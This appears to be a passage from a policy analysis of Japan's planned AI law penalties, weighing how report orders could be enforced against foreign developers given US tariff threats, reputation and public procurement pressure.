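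Unequal enforcement could also discourage foreign companies from opening offices in Japan. Officials can deliver orders to a developer's Tokyo office and inspect it, but a developer that sells the same service from abroad is harder to reach. Requiring both to appoint a representative in Japan would reduce the incentive to stay abroad.

Companies may also hold back investment while they are unsure whether the law covers them, at least until the state designates providers. It is too early to look for this effect in Japan, but in 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta was mainly concerned about data protection, so the case is better evidence about the effect of unclear rules than of large fines.

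Japan has reason to avoid such delays. Kojima (2026), in *「有力なAIができたら事前に見せるように」トランプ氏が大統領令に署名*, reports that Hitachi joined Anthropic's programme for early access to its Mythos model in June. Japan's three largest banks were also expected to get access. All four depend on an American developer's willingness to give them access.

Report orders need not expose a company's most valuable trade secrets. Officials investigating the hospital attack would need the gang's account records and an explanation of the failed safeguard, not the agent's weights. Civil servants who leak secrets can go to prison, but companies can still reasonably fear a break-in at the ministry. The law should therefore let them show officials the most sensitive material without handing over copies.

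### The American government's response

The Trump administration has objected to foreign penalties on American technology companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump threatened tariffs in response to such fines, and in August he repeated the threat against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025, after the EU fined X €120 million, the State Department imposed a US entry ban on a former European commissioner who had promoted the EU's platform law.

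Japan exports many cars and machines to the United States, so even a small fine on an American company could become expensive for Japan if it led to US tariffs. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the drafters apparently had two American companies in mind, which would add to this risk. Japan could answer that the rules apply equally to Japanese and Chinese providers. That answer would be stronger if some Japanese providers met the threshold, but the government wants to spare its own industry.

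American policy has moved closer to Japan's on what information AI companies should give the government. According to Kojima, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 to give the federal government access to models with strong cyber capabilities 30 days before their release. The order relies on voluntary cooperation and does not create a licence. In October the administration made reports of AI safety incidents compulsory, though the penalties are unclear, according to AiSeek's *トランプ政権、AI安全性に関する新規則を導入* (2026). This source is a machine-written news summary, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the US government would find it harder to call a Japanese duty to report serious incidents unreasonable, though it could still object to a fine.

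### Why a company might answer anyway

A company risks its reputation as well as money. Large customers often ask suppliers about legal violations, and a bank may hesitate to use a customer service chatbot whose provider has defied a safety order. One Asia Lawyers Group advises Japanese businesses not to ignore the present guidelines just because the Act has no penalties. But the firm sells compliance work, and its advice applies to businesses with a reputation in Japan. Reputation matters little to a service like 4chan, whose users enjoy its defiance.

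The state can apply more direct pressure through public procurement. Japanese ministries already suspend companies from bidding after serious misconduct, and the government is buying more AI for its own staff. Losing every ministry as a customer might matter more to a provider than a ¥100 million penalty. The state could also use its contracts to require providers to answer safety questions, without creating a new criminal penalty. International procurement rules would require it to apply the same terms to domestic and foreign bidders.

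This pressure also has limits. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and Kojima reports that the exclusion was still in place in early June. Japan should not expect to change a developer's position quickly by threatening much smaller contracts when the world's largest military buyer could not. However, answering a question about an incident is a much smaller concession for a company than giving up a principle.

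Large companies generally try to obey the law in countries where they do business, so their compliance teams may want to answer even if nobody expects Japan to collect the fine. A legal duty would therefore help managers in Tokyo get records from headquarters. It would have much less effect on a provider without staff in Japan, and none on the unknown publisher of an altered model.
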